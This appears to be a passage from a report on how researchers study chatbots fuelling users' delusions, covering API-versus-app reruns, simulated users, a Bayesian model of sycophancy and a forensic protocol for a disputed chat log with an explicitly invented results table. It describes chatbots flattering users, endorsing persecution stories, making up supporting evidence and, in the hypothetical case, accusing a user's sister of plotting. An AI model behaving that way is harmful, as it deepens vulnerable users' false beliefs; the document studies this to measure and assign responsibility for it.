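Most reruns use the API, which lets programmers send text to a model without opening the app. The app may add a system prompt, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured the difference by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app. They began with 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and grandiose ideas. The model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. This gave 56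 conversations of 20 turns each.

GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, on a scale that counts harmful behaviours and weights them by severity. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. An API test could therefore overstate how harmful one model is in the app and understate it for another.

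The date of a test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those from an earlier project that used the same opening messages in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October this had reversed, although the model's API name was the same. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, which suggests that the test was stable and that OpenAI had altered GPT-5.

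This complicates one explanation for the gap in *DelusionEval*. If the app made GPT-4o safer, the API rerun, which lacked the app's instructions, should have looked worse than the original transcripts, but it looked better. However, the app that Kirgis and colleagues tested may have had safeguards that the users in the logs never had, such as the system OpenAI had introduced to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4o.

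The researchers used new accounts and temporary chats, which strengthens the study as a test of steering because no memory from earlier chats could influence the replies. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn in the app. However, the simulated user reacted to each reply, so the user's side of the conversation differed between tests. The human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for overall behaviour), and the sample was small, with 14 conversations per version.

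### Changing one side of a simulated conversation

Researchers can start the same conversation again with a simulated user, which they cannot do with a real one. Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. They varied how paranoid the simulated user was and, separately, gave the chatbot one of six personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because they set the two sides independently, this is better evidence of cause than a log can give. But the same small model played both parties, and if it agrees easily as the chatbot, it may do the same as the user.

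In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on 1,166 real Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, along with a comparison group from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A model used five of each person's posts to imitate them and chatted with GPT-5 and two smaller models for 34 turns. The researchers then scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled delusion-related posts.

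The first group's scores rose by about 0.02 per turn, while the comparison group's stayed level or fell. Both groups used the same chatbots, so the difference came from the users. The researchers then changed only the chatbot's side, by adding the score of the user's latest message to its prompt. The first group's scores now fell by about 0.02 per turn with all three models. The users were the same, so the prompt caused the change. Both the user and the chatbot could steer these conversations, as in the earlier example of Jo, whose chatbot could either doubt her or play along.

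The second result matters for lawsuits because it suggests that a simple change by the company could have turned such conversations around. The evidence would be stronger if it came from real users, who may not follow a chatbot's lead as readily as a model does. The score also measures language rather than belief, so a chatbot could lower it by changing the subject to breathing exercises without changing anyone's mind.

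### A spiral without a persona or an irrational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether a sensible person could fall into a delusional spiral without asking for one. The model's user is a perfect Bayesian, who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user has no persona or custom instructions and starts with no delusion.

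The user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50 per cent confident that it is. In each round, they voice an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making it up if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief accordingly.

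Each report that favours the false answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts out 50 per cent confident in the false answer becomes over 99 per cent confident once reports for it outnumber reports against it by twelve, because 1.5¹² is about 130. This hardly ever happens with an impartial chatbot, since most of its reports favour the true answer. But a sycophantic chatbot supports the false answer when the user happens to voice it, which makes the user more likely to voice it again and receive more support.

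Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10 per cent of rounds, significantly more simulated users became 99 per cent sure of the false answer than with an impartial chatbot. When it was always sycophantic, half of the users did. In that extreme case, the chatbot made users more certain of whichever opinion they had voiced first.

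Banning false statements reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When the user voices the false answer, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence will support it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). A sycophantic chatbot can report that piece, while an impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false answer only 40 per cent of the time. A user who leans far enough towards the false answer will therefore drift further towards it without hearing anything untrue.

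Warning the user also reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, was still significantly more likely to end up deluded when it was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds. Above 50 per cent, the flattery became easy to detect and the danger declined.

This is an ideal test, though of an imaginary conversation, because the researchers could change the level of sycophancy and keep everything else the same. It shows that a chatbot can steer a user who reasons well and hasn't written a persona for it. It can't show how often this happens. The imaginary user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and trusts the chatbot more than many people would. A stubborn person who ignores chatbots would resist better than this user, so the perfect reasoner isn't the upper limit on human resistance that Chandra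 and colleagues describe.

### What users ask for

None of these methods shows what the user wanted. The best evidence of that comes from Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found users asking for ready-made personal messages. Users seem to have sent some of these messages word for word. Conversations that could undermine users' independence were more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and became more common over time.

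Asking for a script is clear evidence that a user wanted the chatbot to take over a task. It's harder to tell what users wanted when the assistant endorsed stories of persecution. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' higher approval of potentially harmful conversations may reflect a conflict between what people like now and what is good for them later. But users rate a reply after reading it, so someone who approves of "CONFIRMED" may have hoped for that answer or been convinced by it.

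### A protocol for one disputed log

Suppose a court appoints an expert to examine Jo's log. At message 40, the chatbot tells her that her sister is plotting against her, and by message 100 she is certain of it. Her family says the chatbot gave her the idea, but the company says Jo asked the chatbot to say it.

Before running any tests, both sides should agree on what counts as an accusation and which replies to test. Otherwise, each side could pick the replies that best support its case. A fair selection might be the first reply containing an accusation, the replies just before and after it, and ten others chosen at random.

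The expert would then ask for:

- Jo's full account export, including abandoned branches, and the original wording of any edited replies
- the exact model version, system prompt and sampling settings in use that day
- the custom instructions, memories and hidden messages that were in the context at message 40
- any ratings that Jo gave
- access to the original model through the app's own software, since the API may behave differently

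The expert should first rerun the conversation without changing anything in it. If the expert generates 200 replies from the original context and none accuses the sister, the expert is probably missing some fact about how the original reply was produced. The company may have altered the model, part of the context may be lost, or Jo may have edited the reply or regenerated it many times. The expert should find out which before going on.

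If the accusation does appear, the expert can change one thing at a time. The table shows a set of invented results.

| What the expert changes | Accusations in 200 replies | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 (30%) | The accusation was a common reply in this context |
| Removes Jo's saved instruction "Never contradict me" | 44 (22%) | Unclear, because chance could explain the difference |
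| Removes the stored memory "Jo's sister often ignores her" | 24 (12%) | The product's summary made the accusation much likelier |
| Replaces the chatbot's earlier hints about the sister with neutral replies | 20 (10%) | The chatbot's own messages did too |
| Changes Jo's "She's ignoring me on purpose" to "She hasn't replied" | 18 (9%) | So did Jo's wording |
| Uses another company's model from the same month | 6 (3%) | A chatbot available at the time could have handled this context better |

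Generating 1,000 replies for each version would show whether the saved instruction mattered. This would probably be affordable, since Moore and colleagues reran all their conversations on GPT-4o and had the replies judged for about $100.

With these results, the company's claim that Jo asked for the accusation would look weak. Her wording contributed, but so did a summary the product generated and the chatbot's earlier hints. The family's claim that the chatbot planted the idea would also be too simple, because the accusation was much rarer when Jo's message was neutral.

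If the rate had stayed near 30 per cent however the expert changed Jo's messages and settings, and had fallen only with another model, the original model would have been the main source of the accusation. If the rate had fallen close to zero without her instruction, and every other model had also accused the sister with the instruction in place, the instruction would have almost determined the reply.

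The branches show how many replies Jo rejected before keeping one. If she accepted the first, selection played no part. If she rejected five reassuring replies and kept the sixth, her repeated attempts had raised the chance of seeing an accusation from 30 to 88 per cent.

The effect of message 40 on the rest of the conversation is harder to establish. The expert could have a model imitating Jo continue the conversation both from the accusation and from a reassuring reply put in its place, then compare the results. At least two models should play her, in case one is unusually easy to persuade. If the simulated Jo becomes just as certain either way, the accusation may have mattered less than it seems. This would be the weakest part of the expert's report, because the real Jo might have reacted differently.

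The protocol can't be fully carried out if the company has deleted the model or can't recover the stored memories. A later version is a poor substitute, given how much GPT-5 changed between August and October 2025. The expert could still establish who first mentioned a plot and whether Jo edited or regenerated anything, but not how likely the model was to make the accusation when she received it.
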